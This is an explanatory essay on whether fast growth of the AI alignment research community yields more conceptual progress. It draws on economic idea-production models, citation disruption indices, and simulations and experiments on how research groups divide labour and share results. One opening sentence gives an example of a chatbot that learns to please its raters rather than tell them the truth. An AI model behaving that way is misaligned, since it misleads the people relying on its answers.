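# Whether rapid growth of the alignment community speeds conceptual progress

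## What is being asked, and how new ideas are counted

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their designers intend. For instance, a chatbot that learns from people's ratings may learn to please the raters instead of telling them the truth, and alignment researchers look for ways to prevent, detect or correct such failures. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, divides the work into training a system to be aligned, and then checking whether the training succeeded and governing the system accordingly. The alignment community consists of the people who do this work in companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and it has grown fast.

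More researchers write more papers, but it is harder to tell whether they also make more conceptual progress. Conceptual progress here means new problem framings, theories or methods that change what other researchers work on. The proposal to train systems on human comparisons of their behaviour qualifies, because much of the field went on to work on it. An experiment that finds a known failure in a newer model may be useful, but it adds a result within an existing framing.

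Growth could affect conceptual progress by changing the total number of new ideas per year, the number per researcher, or the speed at which a field accepts a good idea and builds on it. An increase in one of these need not come with an increase in the others.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to show how total progress can rise while progress per researcher falls. The model has N researchers who each act once per unit of time on average. A researcher either innovates, which raises that person's own knowledge by one step, or assimilates, which means copying a colleague who knows more. In the best-informed version, everyone can see who is ahead, so the leaders innovate and the rest catch up. The frontier then advances at about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time, or about 8 steps for 100 researchers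 and 16 for 400. Quadrupling the community therefore doubles total progress but halves progress per researcher. People spend more of their time catching up when the frontier moves faster, so innovations make up about 8% of all actions in the community of 100 and about 4% in the community of 400.

The same authors also model the case where nobody knows who is ahead and researchers copy colleagues at random. If everyone divides their time evenly between innovating and assimilating, two researchers advance at 0.72 steps per unit of time, and no community, however large, exceeds 1.36. So the benefit of growth can range from substantial to almost nil, depending on how well people can find the best existing work.

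The model assumes that everyone climbs a single ladder of knowledge, so it leaves out rival framings. It also assumes that people recognise and adopt any better idea they meet. Real readers choose among thousands of papers, and Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that in large fields their attention stays on the canon, the small set of most-cited papers that a field treats as its shared foundation. A field could therefore have twice as many good ideas and adopt fewer of them.

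### The scale exponent

Economists model the output of new ideas as a power law, proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is the scale exponent. At λ = 1 output rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and below 1 it rises more slowly. The table shows how output changes when a field quadruples in size.

| λ | Total output, as a multiple of the old total | Output per researcher, as a share of the old average | Contribution of one more researcher, as a share of the old average |
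|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 71% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 25% |

The last column is lower than the one before it because the marginal researcher, the next one to join, adds only λ times the average. If total output is c·S^λ, where c is a constant, its rate of increase with S is λ·c·S^(λ−1). Average output is c·S^λ divided by S, or c·S^(λ−1), so the rate of increase is λ times the average. Suppose λ is 0.5 and 100 researchers have ten new ideas a year between them, an average of 0.1 each. One more researcher raises the total to 10.05, a gain of only 0.05.

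That newcomer may be as productive as everyone else, but colleagues contribute fewer new ideas because the newcomer reaches some of theirs first. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls this the "stepping on toes" effect. It can be accidental, when two teams unknowingly make the same discovery, or deliberate, when firms race for a patent. In the paper's model, each firm expects the average return on its research, but society receives only λ times that return. Someone who judges the value of joining a field by what its present members achieve overestimates it for the same reason.

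Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that economists have reached no consensus on the value of λ. They use 1 as their baseline and try 0.75 as a check. Jones and Williams derive a plausible lower bound of about 0.5 from data on industrial research. Some economists allow for a value above 1, on the grounds that researchers make one another more productive. These values come from work on economies and industries, and the value for alignment could be different.

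The exponent also depends on what one counts. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared hundreds of subfields and found that the number of papers rises slightly faster than the number of distinct authors, with exponents of 1.04 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics. When they instead counted every appearance of an author, so that a person with five papers counts five times, the exponents for the same papers dropped to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.95. The lower figures reflect the fact that papers in larger subfields list more authors. Neither set of exponents is an estimate of λ for ideas, since a field can publish papers in proportion to its size and still produce fewer new ideas per person.

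### Size, growth rate and age

Field size is either the number of active researchers in a field or the number of papers it publishes per year. Chu and Evans measure it in papers, while λ applies to the number of researchers. A count of researchers also depends on who is included. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at organisations that do non-technical safety work, such as policy and advocacy, and a count of technical researchers excludes all of them.

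A field's size, growth rate and age affect its progress in different ways, but they are easy to confuse because old fields tend to be large and large fields have usually grown fast at some point. In a larger field, researchers duplicate more work and have more to read. In a fast-growing field, more of the researchers are inexperienced. If headcount doubles every year and nobody leaves, half the people have been in the field less than a year, whether it has 50 members or 5,000. At 5% annual growth, the share is about one in twenty. Age matters even when headcount stays flat, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first and their successors have more to learn before they can add anything.

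The confusion affects how people interpret the best-known evidence. Bloom and colleagues document a long fall in output per researcher across many industries and conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, which is an effect of accumulated progress. Nunn and colleagues point out that their model produces a similar fall from crowding alone, even if ideas get no harder to find, so falling productivity in a growing field is consistent with either explanation.

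λ may also vary with the speed of growth. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to be serious problems if a field tries to double its research within a year, and lesser ones if the same increase happens gradually. An exponent estimated from slow growth may therefore be too optimistic for a field that is growing quickly. Alignment is young and fast-growing but still small compared with the fields in most citation studies. Evidence about crowding in very large fields may therefore overstate its present problems, and evidence from slow-growing fields may not reflect the difficulty of absorbing so many newcomers.

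### Paradigms

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), popularised the word "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that members of a field share. These determine which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. Within a paradigm, scientists practise what Kuhn called "normal science", a kind of puzzle-solving. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists eventually lose confidence in it, and a new paradigm replaces it. A field is pre-paradigmatic if its members have not yet agreed on a first paradigm and rival schools still argue over fundamentals.

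Alignment researchers often apply that label to their own field. *AI Alignment* describes a field with a shared goal but no shared methodology, which partly fits the label. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a systematic review, found that the literature consists largely of specific techniques and proposals for how to think about the problem. A settled science would probably have fewer such proposals.

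By contrast, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) refers to a "dominant paradigm" of value in AI research. It starts from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, three of which are about training a system on human feedback. Starting from highly cited papers makes a shared tradition easier to find, so the paper is not strong evidence about the field as a whole. It is quite possible that work on human feedback has become normal science while other parts of alignment remain pre-paradigmatic.

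In normal science, researchers agree on which puzzles need solving, so a larger workforce can divide them up. Extra people can't divide the work this way when researchers disagree about what the puzzles are. New arrivals may instead start more schools of thought, or they may all join whichever school is easiest to enter.

### What citations record, and what they miss

Measuring conceptual progress requires a unit for ideas, and Bloom and colleagues admit that choosing one is troublesome. They define an idea by its effect, as a constant percentage improvement in productivity, which works for computer chips because engineers can count transistors. Alignment has no equivalent measure, and counting papers is a poor substitute. Nunn and colleagues note that the annual number of papers has grown exponentially for a century, while estimates of knowledge from citation networks have grown more slowly.

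The remaining measure is citations. Citation data show which earlier works a paper lists and when, across millions of papers, but not why. A citation looks the same whether the paper adopts the cited method or attacks it. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, add that reference lists often omit works that inspired a paper, and that databases omit many publications.

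The disruption index, which Leibel and Bornmann review, is the most widely used attempt to get at new ideas through citations. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it in 2017 for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. It rests on the thought that if later authors cite a new work without citing what it built on, the new work has probably replaced its predecessors. For a given focal paper,

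D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where

- nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references;
- nⱼ is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references;
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The score runs from −1 to 1. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) calls the same formula the "CD index" and treats high values as a sign of disruption and low values as a sign that a paper consolidated earlier work.

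Suppose 10 papers cite only the focal work, 5 cite both it and its references, and 25 cite only its references. Then D = (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 25) = 5/40 = 0.125. That is very high, since the top 5% of papers in Chu and Evans's data begins at 0.0256. One study in Leibel and Bornmann's review found an average of 0.10 for Nobel Prize-winning papers. Another found no significant difference between prize-winning papers and ordinary papers from the same journals, so it is far from certain that the index identifies the work experts value most.

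The score depends heavily on nₖ, the number of papers that cite only the references. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) separates the score into two parts, the balance between nᵢ and nⱼ and the ratio of the references' citations to the focal paper's own. In the example, the balance is 5/15, or 0.33, and the 25 papers that cite only the references lower the score to 0.125. If one of those references had 1,000 citations, nₖ would be at least 995 and D could not exceed 0.005, even with nᵢ and nⱼ unchanged. Citing one of the four highly cited papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* lowers an alignment paper's score in the same way, however original the paper is.

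The index is also flawed for papers with negative scores, because a larger nₖ moves the score towards zero and makes a consolidating paper look less consolidating than it is. Scores also take time to settle. Leibel and Bornmann relay a recommendation to wait at least three years, and describe one paper that took five years to reach a stable score and two that still seemed unsettled after fifteen. Most alignment papers at the big machine-learning conferences are less than three years old.

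A more basic problem for alignment is that much of its thinking never appears in a journal or at a conference. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with blogs, reports and talks. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research. Forum and blog posts are hard to include even in a deliberate catalogue of the field. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that covered papers first, with a way to add posts still in development.

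A post that is missing from a citation database has no disruption score, however many researchers it redirected. Its absence also distorts the scores of papers that cite it. Suppose the references of the earlier focal paper, which scored 0.125, were all forum posts missing from the database. The 5 papers that cite both the focal paper and its references would appear to cite the focal paper alone, and the 25 that cite only the references would drop out. The score would rise to 15/15, or 1, the highest possible. If theoretical work is concentrated on the forum, a citation study of alignment will miss more of the new framings than of the new results.

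## Economic models of what additional researchers produce

The formula S^λ relates new ideas to the number of researchers and ignores what those researchers already know. A field with a good theory may find its next result more easily, while a field that has solved its easy problems has only hard ones left. Economists allow for both possibilities with the idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ · N^λ · A^φ

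where

- N is the number of researchers (S in the simpler formula), and λ is the scale exponent, which is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work;
- A is the stock of ideas the field already has, and φ (phi) determines whether that stock makes the next discovery easier or harder;
- θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else, such as how well institutions support research.

If φ is above 0, past ideas help researchers find new ones. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) connects this case with Newton's line about "standing on the shoulders of giants". If φ is below 0, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, as if the field were "fishing out" its pond. If φ is 0, the stock of past ideas doesn't affect how hard new ones are to find.

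In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ is 1, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that postwar US data contradict this prediction, since research expanded while productivity growth slowed.

To see what the two exponents do, suppose a field has 100 researchers and a stock of 100 ideas, and adds 10 ideas a year. The field then hires another 100 researchers.

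| λ | φ | New ideas per year just after the hiring | New ideas per year once the stock reaches 200 | Years to reach 200 without the hiring | Years to reach 200 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 28 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 10 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 20 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 14 | 7 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

In the second row, output has fallen back to 10 ideas a year by the time the stock has doubled. With the extra 100 people, the field reached its 200th idea in half the time, but anyone who looked only at annual output would conclude that they had achieved nothing.

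That saving of time does not depend on φ. Dividing both sides of the formula by A^φ and integrating gives the time that a field needs to get from a stock of A₀ ideas to a stock of A₁:

time = (1 / θN^λ) · ∫ A^(−φ) dA, taken from A₀ to A₁

N appears only in the first factor, so doubling N divides the time to reach any given stock of ideas by 2^λ, regardless of how hard the remaining ideas are. This divisor is 2 when λ is 1 and 1.41 when λ is 0.5. φ affects how long a discovery takes, and λ determines how much sooner a larger field will reach it. The formula leaves out serial time, the minimum calendar time that a line of research needs however many people work in parallel. λ matters more than φ for whether growth speeds up a field, but economists know less about it.

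### Falling research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the economic growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For the whole economy, they estimate the number of "effective" researchers by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. By this measure, US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, has been flat or falling.

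US research productivity has halved about every 13 years, according to a summary by EdCentral, a British education site. The country would have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

The same pattern appears in narrower cases. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did around 1970. According to the science news site ZME Science, the number of researchers working to raise crop yields grew by a factor of 3 to 25, depending on the crop, while yields grew no faster than before. In pharmaceuticals, research effort rose by 6% a year from the early 1970s while productivity, measured in new drug approvals, fell by 3.5% a year, which implies that approvals rose by only about 2% a year.

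As the model by Nunn and colleagues showed, such a fall can come from crowding as well as from harder ideas. The idea production function allows for both, since dividing it by N and by A gives research productivity as

θ · N^(λ−1) · A^(φ−1)

If λ and φ are both below 1, productivity falls when either N or A rises, and both rose throughout the period. Bloom and colleagues use a baseline λ of 1, which removes N from the expression and attributes the entire fall in productivity to A. Because they assume a value for λ, their result is about φ and provides little evidence about what happens when a field adds people faster.

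*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how AI might accelerate technological progress, shows how much the results depend on that assumption. With λ at 1, the US data for 1930 to 2015 imply that productivity falls with the technology level to the power of 3.1, which corresponds to a φ of −2.1. Lowering λ to 0.75 attributes part of that fall to the growing number of researchers. If growth had been perfectly steady, the power would drop to about 2.3 and φ would rise to −1.3. The paper also considers a formula without fishing out, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 100 to 200 researchers then raises the growth rate by only 15%.

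A third possibility is that θ has fallen. Ritter writes that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appears to blame institutional problems at funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make.

Some economists deny that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and coauthors follow American companies' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. They find that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that their ability to turn ideas into growth is fairly stable, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation. If so, a φ calculated from national productivity growth is too low, because something other than the difficulty of finding ideas has slowed the economy. Patents are a generous measure of ideas,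 since companies can patent minor improvements. Still, the dispute is a reason not to apply a φ of −2.1 to a research field, where nobody measures output by its effect on national income.

### Estimates of λ

Direct estimates of λ exist, but they vary widely. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, describes two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. One found that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly. The other found that returns to additional research effort diminish fairly strongly, as they would if researchers often duplicated one another's work. Together, these findings are nearly the reverse of what Bloom and colleagues assume.

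*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent on research effort going back to 1984. They range from 0.10 to 0.56, and most are below 0.35. Doubling research effort would raise the output of ideas by 7% at the bottom of that range and by 47% at the top. Nearly all the estimates are below the lower bound of about 0.5 that Jones and Williams derived.

Most of the low figures come from equations that relate patents to research spending. These figures may be too low because records of research spending contain errors, and random errors in an input push its estimated exponent towards zero. Patents also follow the research by some years, so an equation that assumes the wrong delay will miss part of the effect.

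According to the survey, researchers also have to choose what to count. Some measure research effort in dollars and others in full-time researchers, while output may be measured in patents or total factor productivity. An exponent for dollars is not an exponent for a field's headcount, because extra money may buy equipment or raise salaries without adding people. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.75 is a reasonable working assumption for a whole economy, but the evidence doesn't exclude 0.3 or 1, and no estimate on the list measures new problem framings.

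### The ability of additional researchers

The calculations so far treat researchers as equally able. Ekerdt and Wu instead replace N with the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability. If a field of 100 takes on another 100 people who are 60% as able, it gains the equivalent of 60 of its original members. With λ at 0.5, its output rises by 26%, compared with 41% if the newcomers were as able as the original members.

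A growing field recruits people who would not have entered it when it was smaller, and this selection effect changes the average ability of its members. Average ability rises or falls depending on whether the marginal recruit is more or less able than the average member, and theory alone cannot determine which.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate it with a Roy model, in which people choose the work that offers them most, given their abilities. Each person has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, and separate abilities specific to research and to other graduate work. People decide whether to go to college, and graduates then decide whether to do research. When college becomes cheaper or a degree more rewarding, people with less general ability enrol, and some of them become researchers.

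Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so the authors infer them from earnings. The National Survey of College Graduates asks people what they mainly do at work, which lets the authors count only the scientists and engineers who do research and development. They then apply the share of researchers in each occupation to census data going back to 1960.

Earnings became more spread out between 1960 and 2017, both among researchers and among other graduates, as one would expect if both groups had taken in many people of lower ability. The survey also followed some people from 2010 to 2015. Those who left research had been earning about 8% less than the researchers who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than those who stayed in other work. If people who switch are close to indifferent between the two kinds of work, the marginal researcher is less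 able than the average one.

The number of US researchers rose about sixfold over the period, and their share of the workforce rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, a factor of 2.3 (the paper's introduction describes it as threefold). By the paper's estimate, the average ability of researchers fell by 49% over the same years. Six times as many researchers with about half the average ability provide about three times the research input, which is a large increase but much smaller than the rise in headcount.

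The correction raises φ substantially. If λ is 1 and knowledge grows at a steady rate, φ equals 1 minus the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of the stock of ideas. The number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, and the paper uses 1.5% as a representative growth rate for technology, which gives a φ of about −0.7. But a 49% fall in researchers' ability over 57 years is a fall of about 1.2% a year, so research input grew by only about 1.4% a year, which gives a φ of 0.07. The corrected estimate no longer shows fishing out, because the apparent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas was due to the decline in researchers' ability.

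Long-run growth in these models is proportional to 1/(1 − φ), so the correction multiplies predicted growth by 1.85. In one standard version with the population growing at 1% a year, predicted growth in income per person rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

These numbers come from a November 2024 draft. The *American Economic Review* has since accepted the paper, and the accepted version extends the data to 2021 and estimates that ability fell by between 37% and 53%, depending on the specification. Its abstract reports significant upward revisions to long-run growth but does not say by what factor. Ekerdt and Wu's July 2026 appendix gives a main estimate of 52.6%. When they repeated the estimation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, most results were within a few percentage points of that figure. The choice of model therefore creates more uncertainty than the size of the sample.

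Selection and duplication both reduce what additional researchers contribute. Selection is temporary because it depends on the share of people who do research and stops when that share levels off. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it continues for as long as the number grows. Earnings help distinguish the two, because an influx of less able recruits widens the spread of researchers' pay and duplication does not.

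The estimate's main weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is the assumption that selection caused the entire increase in the spread of graduates' earnings. If new technology also widened pay differences, for example by rewarding some specialisms far more than others, ability fell by less than they calculate.

Other evidence at least points in the same direction. Scientists and engineers in a US survey cohort that began in 1997 had lower and more varied test scores than those in the 1979 cohort, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s attracted about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu also cite research finding that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark dropped substantially when the country expanded PhD enrolment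 after 2002. The Danish case most closely resembles deliberate, rapid growth in a research field.

Most of the 49% reflects wider college attendance, which matters when applying the figure to alignment. The share of US workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, which brought people of lower general ability into every graduate occupation. Meanwhile, the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

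A single small field competes for people who already have degrees and would otherwise do different skilled work, and has no effect on how many people go to college. Ekerdt and Wu find only weak selection into research among these people. Selection into one specialised field could be stronger than selection into research as a whole, particularly if the ability to devise new problem framings is rare. Their data cannot settle this, because they infer ability from pay and employers may not pay much for that talent.

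### The burden of knowledge

Ekerdt and Wu concede that the later inventors' weaker record may have a cause other than lower ability. The economist Benjamin Jones proposed one in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation must learn what earlier generations discovered before adding to it. As knowledge accumulates, people must either study longer or master a narrower part of the subject.

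Longer study shortens a career. Someone who finishes training at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research instead of 40, an eighth less. Narrower training means that a problem one broadly educated person could once have solved now needs several specialists, who have to find one another and explain what they know. Jones found signs of both effects in US patent records, where inventors became older at their first patent, became more specialised and worked in larger teams.

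The burden of knowledge grows with the stock of ideas, so it lowers φ in the production function, just as fishing out does. The two need different remedies, because fishing out makes the remaining problems harder, while the burden of knowledge means people take longer to reach them. A good textbook, or a theory that replaces twenty separate results with one principle, reduces the burden but doesn't make the remaining problems easier. Recruiting more researchers doesn't reduce the burden on each one, since every recruit has to complete the full training.

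### Which forces should be weak in a young field

The burden of knowledge should be the weakest of these forces in a young field, because it has little literature of its own. A newcomer can reach open questions in months, while a physicist may need most of a decade. But much of alignment requires a working knowledge of machine learning, and some of its theory draws on mathematics, economics or philosophy, so the burden is light mainly for people already trained in the relevant discipline.

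The effect of fishing out in a young field is less clear. The first theories and tools often open up more problems than they solve, which would make φ positive for a time. But if φ is negative, research will get harder sooner in a young field than in an old one, because the increase in difficulty depends on the proportional growth of the stock of ideas, and a small stock can double quickly. A national economy whose level of technology grows 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double it. If the same φ applied, a field that doubled its stock of ideas in three years would see the same increase in difficulty in that time.

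Selection depends on how much of the available talent a field already employs, which has little to do with its age. A field of a few thousand people that recruits from the world's software engineers and scientists will not exhaust the supply. But its early members joined when the work offered little money or prestige, so they were probably more interested in the problem than later recruits, who may come partly for the salary. Yet money and prestige also attract able people who would never have considered an obscure field, which could raise average ability.

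A young field can still duplicate work, because duplication depends on the number of researchers per problem they consider worth working on. A field of 10,000 people with 5,000 such problems has an average of two people on each, while a field of 200 with ten has twenty on each. The smaller field will remain more crowded until someone finds new problems or persuades colleagues to work on neglected ones.

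## Simulations and experiments on groups solving problems

Crowding would matter less if researchers spread themselves sensibly over the available problems and methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that they might not, because a scientific community can do better if some members pursue a theory or method that everyone, including them, considers less promising. In the 1920s and 1930s, for instance, geophysical arguments seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher argues that it was better for geology that someone worked on the theory, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

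### Why everyone may choose the same method

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. A method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each additional person adds less than the one before:

chance of success = p · (1 − e^(−kn))

where

- n is the number of people using the method;
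- p is its chance of success with unlimited people;
- k determines how quickly it responds to extra people.

Kitcher works in symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. At most one of the methods can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. If p is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1 for both, a chemist working alone would have a 4.8% chance with crystallography and 2.9% with model-building. If each chemist picks the method with the better chance, they all pick crystallography.

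| Chemists | Chance of success if all use crystallography | Chance with the best split | Best split (crystallography, model-building) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.2% | 51.5% | 13, 7 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 79.5% | 53, 47 |

Moving seven of the original 20 chemists to model-building helps more than hiring another 80 who all choose crystallography. The loss from everyone choosing the same method also grows with the size of the community, from 8 percentage points to 29.

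Ambition can partly solve the problem. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 20 chemists work on crystallography, each has a 2.2% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to building models would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists keep switching until four are building models, when nobody can gain by moving. The community's chance of success is then 49.8%, which achieves most of the possible improvement.

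This solution can fail if a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's second formula, a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then faster, and then levels off. Suppose there are 100 chemists and each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential. A chemist who switches to model-building alone has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% for staying put, so nobody switches. If a laboratory of ten switches together, each member's chance is 0.8%. Kitcher concludes that a few laboratory directors with the power to redirect their staff can make a community more flexible.

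Kitcher also concludes that very large communities are prone to getting stuck, but this depends on the assumption that the number of people a method needs grows in proportion to the community. If that number stays at 30, then above about 510 chemists, the crystallographers share the prize among so many people that even a lone model-builder does better. Growth therefore encourages people to spread out, unless it also raises the number of people needed to make a new approach credible.

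### Networks of researchers who share results

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) is about researchers who have to learn this by trying methods themselves and from one another's results.

Suppose four medical researchers give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. The two optimists test it, and the other two stay with the old treatment, which everyone already understands. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests count slightly against it. If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody thinks the new treatment is probably better anymore, so nobody tests it again and the group never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have fallen only to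 about 56%, and they would have run another test.

Zollman's simulations repeat this process in larger groups:

1. Each researcher starts with a random estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better.
2. Those whose estimate is above 50% try the new treatment, and the rest use the old one. The old treatment works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
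3. Everyone sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates their estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
4. The process repeats until everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new treatment is better, or until everyone has returned to the old one. In the second case no new evidence can arrive, so the error is permanent.

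Zollman simulated groups of researchers connected either in a ring, where each has two neighbours, or in a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment more often, but the complete network did so much faster. Both differences arise because good and bad results reach everyone at once in a dense network, so a run of bad luck can persuade the whole group to abandon the better treatment. In groups of six, about four times as many people changed course after disappointing results in a highly connected network as in a sparse one.

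Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and it received little attention until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.

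### How far the network result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard and evidence is scarce. In groups of ten, the ring network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when researchers collected more data before each update.

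The ring's advantage in reliability also shrank as groups grew. With Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs in the complete network and 100% in the ring. But they took an average of 1,977 rounds in the ring, almost a hundred times as many as the 20 they took in the complete network.

In this model, growth protects a field against false consensus because a large group collects enough evidence for bad luck to average out. But the model assumes that each newcomer runs more tests of the same question. A new alignment researcher may spend years working within one framing without producing any evidence about whether a rival framing is better. If so, growth doesn't help the field choose between framings, and Zollman's small groups with scarce evidence are the closer comparison.

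Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that researchers can avoid premature agreement without communicating less, either by continuing to test an option that looks worse or by demanding more data before abandoning it. Zollman's 2010 version of the model supports the first remedy, since researchers with strong initial beliefs kept pursuing different approaches even when they saw everyone's results. In another model that Rosenstock and colleagues examined, researchers who often tried the option they thought worse did better in a dense network than in a sparse one.

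Choosing between two treatments is also simpler than most research. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists search a large space of possible approaches for the most significant ones. Communities made up entirely of followers, who are drawn to what others have already discovered, do worse than communities of scientists who ignore one another. Zollman (2025) reviews network models and concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe, because the result depends on the learning problem and other features of the community.

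### A contest with early or late disclosure

Experiments with people test whether real problem-solvers behave like the simulated ones. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) describe the largest contest. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write a program to annotate genetic sequences quickly and accurately. An automated test scored every submission.

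The organisers divided the entrants into three groups of similar size and skill. In the late-disclosure group, people could see one another's scores but not their code. In the early-disclosure group, everyone could read and reuse each submission as soon as it arrived, and half the prize money went to people whose code the winners had built on. The mixed group used late disclosure in the first week and early disclosure in the second.

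| | Late disclosure | Mixed | Early disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Early disclosure produced the best program with the least work, but people explored fewer approaches, partly because they made fewer submissions. Relative to its number of submissions, the early-disclosure group tried new approaches more often, about once every five submissions compared with once every twelve under late disclosure. The way people distributed their efforts is better evidence of convergence. Each active participant tried 1.7 approaches on average instead of 2.0, and submissions were 52% more concentrated by a standard measure. The early-disclosure group also avoided every approach whose best score in the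 whole experiment was below the median.

As in the simulations, sharing made people converge, but here convergence led to a better answer. Wu, Li and Evans (2018), in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*, suggest that the problem was relatively simple, so an approach that did well early was likely to do well later. They argue that the late-disclosure group might have won on a more complex problem. The contest doesn't show whether they are right, because it had only one group under each rule, and a single lucky insight could have decided the top score. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early disclosure generally produces better solutions.

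### Experiments on networks

Mason and Watts's *Collaborative learning in networks* contradicts the simulations more directly. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through one of eight networks. The networks that spread information quickly did better, whereas earlier research had found that slow networks do better when a problem requires a lot of exploration.

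For *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) held 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better solutions to difficult statistical modelling problems. The groups whose networks spread information more slowly won every time. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than the one they had.

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* offers an explanation for such conflicts, based on simulations of ten networks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, which network does better depends on whom people copy. If people adopt the most common solution among their contacts, fast networks do better. Several people must then support a solution before it spreads, so one early success can't take over the group. If people copy whoever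 is doing best, slow networks do better because they give other solutions time to improve. Researchers probably do some of each, so neither experiment settles how connected a research field should be.

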